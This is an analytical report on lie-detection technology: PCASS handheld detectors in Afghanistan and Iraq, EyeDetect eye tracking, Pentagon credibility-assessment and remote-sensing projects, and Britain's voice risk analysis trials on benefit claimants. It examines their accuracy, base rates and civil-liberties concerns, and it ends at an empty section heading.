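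The same reasoning could apply to a polygraph. If a public employer may not demand a political opinion in writing, it is no more legitimate to demand one while the applicant is attached to sensors. The polygraph is arguably worse, because it is easier to write a bland essay than to control sweating and pulse. Asking a career FBI employee about remarks on the director's fitness for office would raise a similar problem, at least if the remarks concerned a public matter.

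The order does not settle that question, because it is a temporary ruling by one trial judge and concerns applicants rather than serving staff with access to secrets. The government clearly has a legitimate interest in asking whether someone gave classified material to a reporter, and since 1988 the Supreme Court has told judges to be very reluctant to second-guess decisions on security clearances. Political appointees, such as those threatened at the Justice Department, can expect less protection than career staff. Proof is also a practical obstacle. The unions could point to an essay question printed in public job listings, but an employee who objects to a polygraph question must first prove what an examiner asked in a closed room.

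## Handheld lie detectors for Afghan and Iraqi recruits

In April 2008 the US Defense Department prepared to give soldiers in Afghanistan a handheld lie detector, the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System, or PCASS. They would use it to screen local police officers, interpreters and allied forces seeking access to American bases, and to narrow the list of suspects after a roadside bombing. The Army had already tried the device in Iraq and expected to deploy it there too. Dedman (2008) reported in *New U.S. weapon*, an msnbc.com investigation, that the Army had bought 94 of the devices at $7,500 each.

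Interrogators had been asking for a tool like this. In April 2007 David Thompson, who led a counterintelligence team at Camp Cropper, a US detention camp outside Baghdad, wrote a memo about screening Iraqis for work as prison officers and interpreters. His team wanted to know who had links to militias or might carry information out for prisoners, and it often relied on little more than instinct. Thompson wrote that demand for interrogators had lowered recruiting standards, so more of them were young and inexperienced.

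Before the handheld detectors, interrogators in Iraq and at Guantanamo Bay had used a voice stress analyser, a laptop program meant to detect lies from a speaker's voice. A Pentagon study found it no better than flipping a coin, according to ABC News' *'Innocent Until Proved Guilty?'* (2006). The military had released several suspected terrorists because of the analyser's results before the Pentagon ordered a halt to its use.

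James Clapper, then under-secretary of defense for intelligence, authorised PCASS in October 2007, about five years before he expanded the use of polygraphs against leakers. His memo barred using the device on US personnel, and the department's staff took the full polygraph instead. Afghans and Iraqis were given PCASS, at least as a first test, although both supporters and critics expected it to be less accurate than the polygraph.

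### How the test works

The operator types the questions into a commercial handheld computer. Three wires connect it to sensors on the person's hand. Two electrodes measure skin conductance, and a fingertip clip shines light through the skin to track the pulse. Unlike a full polygraph, PCASS does not record breathing or blood pressure, and it cannot detect attempts to fool it, such as unusual movements.

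An interpreter asks about 20 questions in Persian, Arabic or Pashto. Some are harmless ("Are the lights on in this room?") and others are accusing ("Are you a member of the Taliban?"). The operator taps the screen when each question begins, to mark where the software should look for a response, and then enters the answer. The test takes about 12 minutes, according to *Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)*, a technical summary. After about another minute of processing, the screen shows green for truthful, red for deceptive or yellow for undecided.

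The operator has no part in the scoring. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University wrote the algorithm. It had also written PolyScore, a polygraph program that the National Research Council reviewed in 2003. The laboratory set the algorithm to show red on slight evidence of deception, because passing a liar in a war zone could be disastrous. At the Pentagon's request, it also tried to limit yellow results. Its researchers called the choice of decision rules "both non-trivial and subjective".

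The department gave operators only a week of training because the computer made the judgement, while its polygraph examiners take a 13-week course and a six-month internship. Most PCASS operators had military training as interrogators, but some were as young as 20.

### The validation studies

Before approving the device, the Pentagon tested it on 226 people: Army recruits at Fort Jackson in South Carolina, and civilians in Columbus, Ohio, who had answered classified advertisements. All were Americans and took the test in English. The researchers used mock crimes and assumed that about half of the participants were lying.

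Senior Pentagon officials saw an accuracy figure of 82 to 90 per cent. Dedman obtained the underlying studies and found that the researchers had left out the yellow (inconclusive) results. Including them lowered the range to 63 to 79 per cent. *Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System (PCASS)* gives combined figures from five laboratory studies that show a similar gap. Accuracy was 80 per cent without the inconclusive results, which made up about 23 per cent of the total. Of every 100 people tested, about 77 received a red or a green, and the result was right for about 62 of them.

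Counting every yellow result as a failure is harsh, since the device has not given a wrong answer. But leaving yellows out makes the device look better than it is, because it can avoid errors by returning yellow in difficult cases, and a soldier at the gate must still decide what to do with those people.

A full polygraph tested on a similar scenario gave far fewer inconclusive results. In *Air Force Modified General Question Test Validation Study*, Senter, Waller and Krapohl (2008) asked the deceptive participants to place a simulated bomb beside a road. The polygraph classified 83.8 per cent of all participants correctly, with one inconclusive result. It was right about 91.7 per cent of the truthful people but only 75.8 per cent of the deceptive ones. Donald Krapohl headed the PCASS project and James Waller was its lead instructor, so the comparison does not come from opponents of the device.

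Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who had led the National Research Council's polygraph study, reviewed the unclassified PCASS research for Dedman. He objected that the device's promoters had conducted and paid for the studies, that the samples were small, and that mock crimes did not reproduce the stresses of war. He said that sending the instruments to Iraq and Afghanistan without serious scientific assessment was "a mockery of what we advocated in our report". He described PCASS as "a streamlined version of the polygraph" that offered no new method of detecting deception.

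### Testing through an interpreter

Krapohl told Dedman that it was "virtually impossible to do a validity study in a war zone". The trials in Iraq and Qatar checked only whether the device was easy to use and would survive the conditions. The Pentagon therefore had no measured error rate for the people it planned to test, and several reasons to expect more errors than in the laboratory.

One reason is fear. *National Security and the Assessment of Individual Credibility* (Happel, Spitaletta and colleagues, 2017), from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that produced the PCASS algorithm, points out that experiments usually cannot create the stress of a test that matters or, even with cash rewards, a realistic motive to deceive. A volunteer in Ohio had little to lose by failing, but an Afghan interpreter might lose a job and a man detained after a bombing might lose his liberty, so even honest people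 had good reason to fear a question about the Taliban.

Translation can also introduce errors. An interpreter may pause, rephrase or add an explanation, so the person responds earlier or later than the software expects. The interpreter may also make a question sound more or less accusing, and an operator who does not speak Pashto is unlikely to notice. The Army wanted to use PCASS to screen interpreters too, so the test relied on members of a group whose loyalty it was meant to check.

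Even when a question is translated correctly, the person may understand a key word differently. Reis (2020), in *Counterintelligence in Afghanistan*, a field study carried out in Kabul in 2017 and 2018, describes a PCASS test of an Afghan suspect that touched on corruption. American and European advisers thought an episode in his past was clearly corrupt. He did not, and the device turned green. The sensors may have worked correctly, since the man apparently believed his answer. Reis suggests that operators explain each term before the test. That might settle what counts as corruption, but "support for the Taliban" would be harder to define for someone who has a brother in the movement or pays it for protection.

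Keller-McNulty and colleagues told the Pentagon in October 2008 that culture complicates the detection of deception. They noted that research on the problem typically used university students and concentrated on differences in language. They also argued that many people in the eastern Mediterranean and Middle East learn from childhood to deceive outsiders, and so might lie without much stress. If so, a test that measures stress would pass the infiltrators it was meant to catch. But they supported this argument mostly with anecdotes and the history of Greek words, and an interrogator who accepted the claim might also distrust honest people.

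### What green and red tell a commander

Suppose the laboratory accuracy carried over to Afghanistan, and soldiers tested 10,000 people, including 100 infiltrators. Assume the device works equally well on infiltrators and everyone else, giving 23 per cent of each group a yellow result and judging 80 per cent of the rest correctly. Each person then has a 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.616 chance of a correct result and a 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154 chance of a wrong one.

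| Result | Infiltrators | Everyone else | Share who are infiltrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 15 | 6,098 | 0.25% (about 1 in 400) |
| Yellow | 23 | 2,277 | 1% (1 in 100) |
| Red | 62 | 1,525 | 3.9% (about 1 in 26) |

Before the test, each person has a one in 100 chance of being an infiltrator. A red result raises that chance to about one in 26, which is a reason to look further but far from proof. A green result lowers it to about one in 400, but 15 infiltrators have still passed. A yellow result does not change it.

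The algorithm leaned towards red, so the real device would probably pass fewer infiltrators and flag more innocent people than the table shows. The combined accuracy figure is not enough to calculate either number.

### The triage defence

The Pentagon told critics that PCASS was for triage and that its rules forbade soldiers to make final decisions based on the result. Krapohl said in Fox News' *GIs in Afghanistan to Get Hand-Held Lie Detectors* that it would be one of several tests. He told Dedman that soldiers had no good way to check local applicants' backgrounds, and that even a device with 60 per cent accuracy would be better than their existing methods. He argued that if 100 people apply for ten jobs, 90 will not get one anyway, so a commander might reasonably choose from the 50 who get a green result.

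This argument has some force when there are many more applicants than jobs. In the example above, hiring only people with a green result cuts the expected number of infiltrators among the recruits by three-quarters. It also excludes, without further inquiry, the 38 per cent of honest applicants who receive a red or yellow result. This makes the result a final decision, despite the rules. The comparison with hiring does not hold for bombing suspects, because the Army has no fixed number of places to fill and a false red could keep an innocent person in detention.

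Fienberg was more worried about the people who passed. Soldiers would question someone again after a red result, but a liar with a green result might escape further scrutiny. Thompson's memo gave Fienberg reason to worry, because it proposed that interrogators focus on people with red results.

Like any screening, triage also needs a more accurate test for the people it flags. People who got a red result from PCASS were then interviewed or given a full polygraph. But the interviewers might have been the same inexperienced interrogators the device was meant to help, and the polygraph relies on much the same bodily signals as PCASS.

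The later record in Afghanistan gives the triage defence some support. Afghan intelligence units carried out more than 30,000 PCASS tests between December 2012 and June 2016, and more than 400 Afghans lost positions close to coalition forces as a result, according to figures Reis cites. At the laboratory error rate, 30,000 tests would produce about 4,600 reds even if none of the people tested were infiltrators. Either the units cleared most people with a red result, as they should have, or the device gave far fewer reds than the laboratory studies imply. The figures do not show how many of the 400 were infiltrators or how many infiltrators passed. Neither Dedman nor Reis identifies anyone who suffered because of a false red, so the error rates are the only guide to the number of people harmed.

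Defenders could point to attacks by Afghan soldiers and police, which had killed more than 140 coalition troops since 2007. Reis reports that such attacks fell after the programme began, but thinks that other tools probably contributed, including equipment that extracted data from suspects' phones. Coalition forces were also reducing their presence, which left fewer soldiers to attack. Reis relied partly on informal conversations with NATO advisers and their Afghan counterparts, who had a stake in the programme. Even the advisers were concerned that the number of tests was very high, and Reis found that quality had suffered and that units struggled to keep trained operators.

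### Lie detectors that could be hidden

Nobody could use PCASS in secret, because it had to touch the person's hand. Other Pentagon projects were meant to work without contact. According to Harper's, one of them, Remote Personnel Assessment, was to use microwave or laser beams on "moving and non-cooperative subjects" without their knowledge.

In 2015 The Intercept published details of an Army project called RED-FLAG, which used a thermal camera to observe skin pores opening under stress. A slideshow from 2009 compared foreheads, fingers and noses in "relaxed" and "upset" conditions. According to the slideshow, researchers had "established definitively" a correlation between pore count and nervous system activity, and the technology was "ready for real bad guys". A patent filed the same year included a drawing of the equipment hidden in another room. Even if the correlation was sound, it would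 show only that a camera could replace the electrodes, and would leave open whether either could detect a lie.

RED-FLAG never got beyond development, and an Army spokesperson did not explain why. In 2012 another Pentagon office gave the company EOIR Technologies nearly $100,000 to develop a handheld version that would also measure breathing and small facial movements. The Pentagon did not fund it after the first research phase. A Pentagon review of technologies that year mentioned a head-mounted device, then under development, that would measure pupils, skin moisture and heartbeat and send a "real-time" judgement of credibility to a tablet.

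Before the Army made the RED-FLAG slides, it had received a warning in the 2008 review by Keller-McNulty and colleagues, which its night vision laboratory sponsored. The reviewers examined seven kinds of measurement planned for a Homeland Security screening system, including pore counting, and found little or no validation of any of them for predicting an intention to cause harm.

They were also sceptical of the evidence that remote sensors could measure the body accurately. In the published tests of a laser that measured heartbeat from one or two metres away, people lay still with reflective strips on their skin. The researchers also used a conventional heart recording to locate the beats in the laser signal, then checked the laser against that same recording.

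The reviewers found a different problem in a thermal imaging study by Tsiamyrtzis and colleagues, which used temperature changes around the eyes to classify participants as deceptive or truthful and reported that 87 per cent of the classifications were correct. With unfiltered data, the method classified only 22 of the 39 people correctly, or 56 per cent. The higher figure appeared after the researchers filtered the signal, which changed the result for 14 people, and they did not explain why the filter was necessary.

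## Eye tracking and cameras in job screening and security clearances

In 2014 Converus, a company in Utah, began selling employers EyeDetect, a lie detector that does not touch the body. It uses a camera to record a person's eyes while they answer questions on a computer. Converus launched it in Mexico, according to Engadget, and by 2017 it was used in 34 countries for job interviews and corporate investigations, CNN (2017) reported. The US Defense Department has since tried EyeDetect on some of its personnel. The department has also started a separate programme to replace the polygraph's wires with cameras and other contactless sensors.

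### How EyeDetect produces a score

The person marks a series of statements on a screen true or false while an infrared camera records their eyes. In a test for a driving job, one statement might be "I have never been convicted of a crime." Software then works out where the eyes paused and for how long, how far they jumped, and whether the person went back to reread. It also measures pupil size, blinking, response time and mistakes.

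The University of Utah, where the test was developed, explains that it compares a person's reactions to two kinds of question, those the testers already know the person is answering truthfully and those they are unsure about. The test counts the person as deceptive if the reactions differ reliably, and as truthful if they differ little or not at all.

A statistical model combines the measurements into a credibility score. In its simplest form, such a model is a weighted sum:

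score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x is the difference in a measurement, such as average pupil size, between the two kinds of question. Each w is a weight that the developers choose so that the sum best separates known liars from known truth-tellers in earlier tests. A threshold then turns the score into a pass or a fail.

The theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and that the effort shows in the eyes. Unlike the older theory behind the polygraph, it does not require the liar to be afraid. Todd Mickelsen, the president of Converus, told Utah Business (2022) that a person's pupils widen by up to a tenth of a millimetre when they lie. The Utah scientists who began to explore the idea in 2002 included John Kircher and David Raskin, whom Mickelsen credits with inventing the first automated polygraph.

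However, telling the truth can also take effort. Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University who studies lie detection, gave The Intercept the example of being asked what you did exactly a year ago. Making up a story is probably easier than remembering. Pupils also widen in dim light, with fear or interest, and with some medicines. People read more slowly when they are tired, when the wording is unfamiliar or in a second language, and when they are careful because a job depends on the answer.

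Comparing people with themselves deals with some of these problems. Someone who always reads slowly will read both kinds of statement slowly, so the difference in reading time stays small. But this method shares a weakness with the comparison question test, because an honest driver may well find a statement about smuggling drugs more alarming than a neutral one.

### The evidence and who produced it

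Most of the published evidence comes from the people who invented the test. In an early experiment, *Effectiveness of pupil diameter in a probable-lie comparison question test for deception*, Honts, Kircher and colleagues examined whether pupil size could supplement or replace one of the polygraph's usual measures. Half of the 24 participants stole $20 from a secretary's purse as a mock crime. With 12 people in each group, a single wrong result changes that group's accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

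*Lyin' Eyes*, the first main study of the reading test, by Cook, Hacker and colleagues, also used mock crimes and classified 85 per cent of participants correctly. When guilty participants answered a statement deceptively, their pupils widened more but they spent less time reading it, perhaps because they wanted to get past it quickly. A model can use a consistent difference in either direction, but a pattern that comes from people's tactics is less dependable because they may change tactics once they know what the camera records.

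Kircher and Raskin (2016), in *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test*, reviewed the research on their own invention. They disclosed financial interests in Converus and said the university had approved a plan for managing conflicts of interest. Kircher is also the company's chief scientist. Other work came from the same laboratory. A master's thesis by Patnaik (2013) examined whether asking directly about illicit acts affected accuracy, and Kircher chaired the committee for Patnaik's doctoral thesis (2015). Kircher and three other members of the original Utah team also co-wrote *Effects of Direct and Indirect Questions on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* (Bovard, Kircher and colleagues, 2019).

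MIT Technology Review (2020) reports in *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* that Converus, when asked for evidence, cited a few studies showing about 85 per cent accuracy, with samples of up to 150 people. Mickelsen added that the company had trained its algorithm on hundreds of thousands of interviews. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because an algorithm can learn to detect lying only if its training data records who lied, and in most job interviews nobody finds out.

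One sceptic was Charles Honts, who sits on the Converus advisory board and led the 2021 analysis that defended the polygraph. He found EyeDetect interesting but did not use it, because the data were limited and came mostly from one laboratory. Until other researchers had replicated the results, he said, "I'd be reluctant to use it in the field." Because Honts is not hostile to lie detection, his doubts carry more weight than those of the polygraph's usual critics.

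Converus says that its results carry over to real life. Russ Warner, a member of its management team, told The Intercept that a study of more than 300 people had found no significant difference between eye responses in the laboratory and in the field. This is useful evidence if the researchers knew which of the people in the field were lying. But the two settings could still differ, because a study with too few participants or overly noisy measurements can miss a real difference. Warner also conceded that the company had not tested EyeDetect for all of its customers' uses, which include marriage counselling.

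A newer version, EyeDetect+, adds traditional polygraph measures such as heart rate, and Converus claims it is 90 per cent accurate. Meijer objects that truthful people can react strongly too, a basic problem that better sensors do not solve. Warner answered that the critics misunderstand correlation, arguing that no test could tell liars from truthful people if bodily changes had no correlation with lying. He is right that a test can be useful without measuring lying directly. But the correlation has to hold among the people an employer tests, and studies of student volunteers in a mock crime cannot establish that.

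### Drivers, credit staff and other employees

Latin America became an important market for EyeDetect. FedEx in Panama and Uber in Mexico used it to screen out drivers with criminal histories, according to Hot Air's *The race to create a perfect lie detector* (2019). The credit agency Experian tested its staff in Colombia to check whether they were manipulating its database to get loans for relatives. Other customers included the government of Afghanistan, which had already used the American handheld lie detector. Converus said that McDonald's, Best Western, Sheraton and IHOP had used its software in Panama and Guatemala. Much of this would have been illegal in the United States under the 1988 law on lie detectors.

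The law exempts police forces, and those in Salt Lake City and Columbus, Georgia, have used EyeDetect on job applicants. Hot Air reported that EyeDetect's customers included dozens of local police departments, though the Policing Project's *Five-Minute Biometrics Primers* describes police use as limited.

The Latin American tests had different consequences for the people who took them. If an Experian employee failed, the company could check its own records, which might show altered credit files or loans to the employee's family. A driver who failed before being hired could simply be turned down. Neither Converus nor these customers appear to have published how many people failed, what happened to them, or how many of them had told the truth.

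Suppose 1,000 people apply for driving jobs, 100 of them are hiding a criminal record, and the test is right 85 per cent of the time for both honest and dishonest applicants. It flags 85 of the 100 who are hiding something and 135 of the 900 who are not. An employer that rejected all 220 would turn away more honest applicants than dishonest ones, since about 61 per cent of those flagged are honest. Screening for spies would give far worse results, because espionage is rarer than a criminal record. Where the employer can get a police certificate, it would show directly whether an applicant has a record.

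Supporters argue that EyeDetect is cheaper than a polygraph and less biased, because it does not rely on an examiner. Juan Becerra, an investigator who used to work with polygraphs at the FBI, told CNN that it would change the field. Automation removes disagreement between examiners, but Leonard Saxe, a social psychologist at Brandeis University, told The Intercept that a wrong reading from a machine is just as unreliable as one from a person. If a model misreads people with poor eyesight or little schooling, it will repeat that error for every employer that uses it, whereas mistakes by human examiners vary from one examiner to another.

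Converus has since released a phone version called VerifEye. Mickelsen told TechBuzz News that one company Converus had talked to could run more than a million tests a year. If VerifEye were as accurate as Converus claims EyeDetect is, a million tests would give about 150,000 wrong results. Mickelsen calls VerifEye an "overt" test that directly measures a person's memory of past experiences, and says credibility can be a strong predictor of reliability and trustworthiness.

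That language resembles the Pentagon's definition of credibility assessment, which also refers to memories, as FAS reported. But the camera measures pupils and eye movements. From these the software infers effort, then deception, and then, according to Mickelsen, what sort of employee the person will be. The laboratory studies test only whether the measurements can identify deception.

### The Pentagon's trials

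American defence scientists considered eye tracking before EyeDetect went on sale. The 2008 review by Keller-McNulty and colleagues included it among several remote sensing methods, none of them mature, as the Federation of American Scientists (2021) noted when the review became public. The reviewers were mainly interested in sensing people from a distance, which is harder than recording someone sitting at a screen.

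Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traces the Pentagon's later interest in EyeDetect through budget documents. The National Center for Credibility Assessment, the Pentagon's centre for lie detection, led the research. According to ClearanceJobs (2023), the centre moved in late 2021 from the Defense Intelligence Agency to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances.

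By 2022 the centre was testing the system at the Defense Intelligence Agency on "personnel undergoing specialized training". The budget documents describe the results as mixed. This is the closest thing to an independent test of EyeDetect, but Biometric Update gives no accuracy figures.

The centre then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government laboratory in Tennessee, to write a new scoring algorithm that the government would own. According to Biometric Update, this suggests that officials meant to keep the technology. Officials may also have wanted a model they could inspect, because a mixed result might come from the company's scoring rather than the eye measurements.

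Congress added $3 million for "ocular-motor deception detection capabilities" in the 2023 financial year, without naming a sponsor. DCSA told Biometric Update that it was evaluating commercial eye-tracking systems because Congress required it to. Converus had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars lobbying defence and intelligence agencies, according to disclosures that The Intercept reviewed. It also put a former acting head of US Customs and Border Protection on its board. Neither account connects the lobbying to the $3 million.

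In the next stage, Texas A&M University carried out a field evaluation overseen by the University of Maryland. It used a version of EyeDetect that covers several issues in one session. According to the budget documents, the issues would be "relevant to the Texas-Mexico border" and the people tested would differ from those in the Oak Ridge studies. Unnamed insiders told Biometric Update that the aim was to see how the method worked on different groups under different kinds of stress, not to prepare it for border checks.

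Covering several issues gives an honest person more chances to fail. If the risk of a false positive were 15 per cent on each of four issues, and the four results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48.

One person's results are unlikely to be fully independent, because someone who is nervous about one issue is often nervous about all of them. Under these assumptions, the true figure would therefore be between 15 and 48 per cent.

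### Continuous vetting

In 2025 DCSA moved most of the programme's money, nearly $8 million, from its research budget for insider threats to an account for a computer system that monitors people who already hold positions of trust. The system is meant to combine reports of insider threats, alerts about cleared staff and other personnel data. DCSA's 2026 budget documents still mention collecting EyeDetect data at one or more field sites, but list no new money for it.

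The system supports continuous vetting. The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years. Under a reform that began in 2018, computers continuously check criminal, financial and other records and alert an analyst when they find a possible problem. Mark Livingston, a senior DCSA official, said in 2024 that the agency now finds possible problems with holders of secret clearances more than seven years sooner than before. For example, his colleague Heather Green said, an analyst would see a Friday arrest on Monday morning.

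This is a strong argument for checking records continuously, but a much weaker one for adding eye-tracking scores. An analyst can confirm an arrest with the police, and the employee can show that the record belongs to somebody else, but neither has a comparable way to check a low credibility score.

It is also uncertain whether DCSA plans to add such scores. Green said that the data source in use was not based on biometrics "but it will be in the future". Biometric Update treats the remark as a public link between continuous vetting and the eye-tracking research. But Green was discussing a source of criminal records, so she may have meant fingerprints, which police routinely use to match people to records. The transfer of funds shows that officials put the two projects under one budget heading, but not that anyone has combined their data.

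Current rules do not support using the scores as evidence. Biometric Update examined the two directives that govern what cleared staff must report and how officials decide who may have access to secrets, and found nothing in either that authorises eye-movement data, biometric credibility scores or automated deception detection. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a separate directive when it wanted investigators to look at social media, but it has issued no equivalent for biometric data.

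Biometric Update calls this a grey area, but Warner told The Intercept that two other directives prohibit any credibility assessment method except the polygraph, and that this was why Converus had been lobbying. Either way, an agency would lack clear authority to base a clearance decision on an EyeDetect score. The directives would not necessarily stop a low score from prompting another interview or a closer look at someone's finances. When Biometric Update asked about future rules, DCSA referred it to the Director of National Intelligence's office and said that DCSA would give its research results to decision makers to inform possible future use.

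### Polygraph+

The Pentagon is also trying to automate the polygraph. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, invited bids for a project called Polygraph+. According to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*, the Pentagon faced a backlog of security clearances, and its examiners still had to prepare, collect and analyse polygraph data by hand.

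The unit asked for sensors that measure breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductance, pupil size and eye movement without touching the person. It preferred remote devices such as high-definition, depth or thermal cameras. It also wanted software to combine and score the signals in place of a human examiner, and a display to show the evaluator the results in real time. Companies would first compare the available sensors and scoring methods, then test and improve prototypes in a laboratory, and then prepare them for the Pentagon's networks.

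In its solicitation, the unit asked for contactless sensors "validated against current CA [credibility assessment] measures". As with RED-FLAG, agreement with those measures would show only that a camera could replace the polygraph's sensors. The unit also required the new system to outperform the existing one. To show this, the companies would need to test it on people whose truthfulness was known by some other means.

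The unit chose two companies, Presage and Altec. Presage was adapting a medical product that uses consumer cameras, and Altec had decades of experience building devices that monitor signals from the body, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool*. Four universities were to evaluate the prototypes over about two years, checking them against health care standards and the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence. In July 2024 a journalist requested the companies' bids and any accuracy results (Feathers (2024), in *DIU credibility assessment open solicitation submissions*). The Pentagon eventually sent a final response, but accuracy figures for the two prototypes do not seem to have become public.

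### Measuring a pulse from video

Remote pulse measurement works because each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs light, so the skin becomes very slightly darker and then lighter again. A camera can record this change even though the eye cannot see it. Software finds the face in each frame and extracts a faint wave from the changing colours. The frequency of the wave gives the heart rate, so 1.2 cycles a second means 72 beats a minute.

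Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, explain that lighting, the camera and movement can easily swamp the pulse signal in video of a face. They trained neural networks on videos of people sitting still, reading aloud, turning their heads and pedalling an exercise bike, with some conditions filmed under three levels of light. Movement harmed the estimates far more than dim light did. They also found that a network could use the right part of the face and still misestimate the pulse.

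The length of the recording sets another limit. Chen and Nordling used clips of 5.12 seconds, for which the natural spacing between distinguishable frequencies is

60 / 5.12 ≈ 11.7 beats a minute.

Software can estimate values in between, but it cannot add information missing from the clip. A 30-second clip reduces the spacing to 2 beats a minute, which is fine for a medical check on someone at rest. But a lie detector has to link a change to a particular question, and half a minute of interview may include several questions and answers.

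A research competition in 2026 showed how much the error in estimating heart rate from facial videos depends on the setting. In *SVC 2026*, organised by Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), three teams trained their software on four collections of facial videos. The organisers tested it first on new recordings from one of those collections, then on videos of people driving, from a collection not used in training. The table gives the average error in beats a minute, with the correlation between estimated and true heart rates in brackets. A correlation of 1 means the estimates track the true rate perfectly, and 0 means they do not track it at all.

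| Team | Familiar collection | Unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| GDMU_ZZU | 3.2 (0.86) | 17.8 (0.04) |
| RPM_HFUT | 6.7 (0.57) | 10.6 (0.26) |
| zin_chou | 15.2 (0.05) | 17.7 (0.06) |

The team that did best in the first test did worst in the second, and even the winner of the second test was wrong by more than ten beats a minute on average. A difficult question may change the pulse by only a few beats, so errors of this size would hide the change. Pulse is hard to measure in a moving car, and results should be better in a well-lit interview room. Three teams are also too few to show the limits of the technology. But the competition suggests that a company's figures from its own recordings are a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues list skin tone among the things that can interfere with the measurement, so errors might also be larger for some groups than for others.

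Polygraph sensors must touch the body, and EyeDetect requires people to sit and read statements. Remote pulse measurement needs only a clear view of the face, which an employer already has in any video interview. An organisation could run the software during the interview, or on a good recording long afterwards, without telling the person. The Polygraph+ solicitation, as DefenseScoop describes it, does not request secret tests, but a contactless sensor would remove the main physical obstacle to them, even if its readings were too poor to justify any conclusion about the person.

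### The dispute over "Modernizing Polygraph"

In autumn 2026 the Pentagon had to explain how much artificial intelligence it was putting into its lie detector tests. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reported that declassified slides and earlier department statements indicated that, as of July, the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. According to the slides, researchers had been developing models to scan spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech".

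National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors told the reporter that such tools lacked scientific support, would compound errors, and might violate civil liberties in a field where people already have few. Errors could compound, for example, if an examiner who was unsure about a chart treated the software's finding of deception as separate evidence, when both reflected the same nervousness.

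DCSA replied to the criticism by email on 30 September. It said that "active research and development" for the effort, called Modernizing Polygraph, did not include generative AI or large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. It said the work also did not include voice analysis, micro-expressions (tiny facial expressions), or a method of coding facial movements to identify emotions. The agency added that it would keep watching these technologies in case they became useful.

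The statement rules out much of what had worried the critics, but only for current research. It does not make clear whether DCSA had dropped the excluded tools since July or had never included them in this effort. It also does not exclude pupil measurement or remote pulse measurement.

DCSA also did not address the other models on the slides, which look for deceptive speech. Its statement excluded voice analysis, but software can analyse an interview transcript without the audio, and older kinds of language software can classify text without being large language models. The agency could therefore continue working on the deceptive-speech models without contradicting its statement.

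A later version of Sternstein's article replaced "trustworthiness" with "loyalty" in the headline, but the slides, as the article describes them, are about deception and trustworthiness.

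## Voice analysis of benefit claimants' phone calls in Britain

Between 2007 and 2010, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions paid for trials of software meant to detect lies in benefit claimants' voices during phone calls. The method, called voice risk analysis, works over an ordinary phone line and, unlike a polygraph or a camera, needs no extra equipment near the person, so it is the easiest way to test someone covertly. *Detecting Deception* (2011), a briefing for members of parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, points out that people may therefore not know they are being tested.

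Insurers were already using the technology. The outsourcing company Capita had acquired the exclusive right to use it with British public bodies, according to Benefits and Work (2005), a site for claimants. The London borough of Harrow began the first trial in May 2007, and six more councils followed that year. In January 2008 the department added a call centre in Lincoln and five job centres in Nottinghamshire. A second phase began in late 2008 with 18 more councils. The two phases cost £2.16 million.

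### How a call worked

*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010), a study for the department, describes the procedure in four councils during the second phase. The calls concerned housing benefit, which helps with rent, and council tax benefit, which helps with a local property tax. Some people were making a new claim, and others were having an existing one reviewed.

Claimants first filled in the usual paper form, which staff used to choose suitable people to call. Staff left out complicated cases, such as students and the self-employed, and tried to exclude people who were very elderly or had a learning disability or mental illness.

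The operator began with simple questions, such as the claimant's name and address, so that the software could record the person's normal pitch and tone. The script then moved on to income, savings and other details of the claim. If the software rated an answer as risky, a message flashed on the operator's screen and a beep sounded in the earpiece. The operator carried on with the script without challenging the answer.

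At the end, the operator put the claimant on hold and decided whether the claim was high risk. The operator based this decision on the beeps, on "behaviours" such as evasive answers, nervous laughter or aggression, and on experience. At one call centre, staff at first needed at least six behaviours and three beeps to call a claim high risk, but they later relied more on their own judgement.

Councils fast-tracked low-risk claims. A high-risk result could lead to a second call with freer questioning, a request for documents, a home visit or a formal interview. In Barking and Dagenham, claimants had 24 hours to ring back for the second call. If they did not, the council sent a letter giving them another chance, and cancelled the claim if they still did not respond.

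Staff in Coventry saw it as a success when claimants under suspicion failed to ring back. Some of them were probably hiding something, but an honest person might also give up out of anxiety or confusion, and the council would not find out why.

The research does not include the people most likely to have suffered, those whom the test wrongly flagged. The department could not supply enough of their records, so Adams and colleagues interviewed 43 claimants who had all been rated low risk. One of them, a man in Aberdeen with depression and anxiety, still said he had felt nervous throughout the call and that his legitimate claim "had been questioned to the highest degree".

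### What claimants were told

Operators read out a message saying the council recorded and analysed calls using "techniques and technology for the purpose of fraud prevention and detection". The message did not mention the voice, stress or lie detection. Barking and Dagenham also sent claimants a letter about the trial, but most of the claimants interviewed across the four areas did not know that software had analysed their voices. After the researchers read them the message, about half said they remembered something like it, and several admitted they had not really listened. One senior operator could recall only five people in three years asking about a lie detector.

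The councils disclosed the recording but left its purpose vague. Claimants could opt out of the call, but that choice meant little to people who did not know what the software was for. Adams and colleagues noted that not knowing had spared people anxiety, which might be a reason not to explain the process fully. Fear of the test could make an honest person sound stressed, but keeping people ignorant of its purpose also removes any deterrent effect.

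### What the software measures

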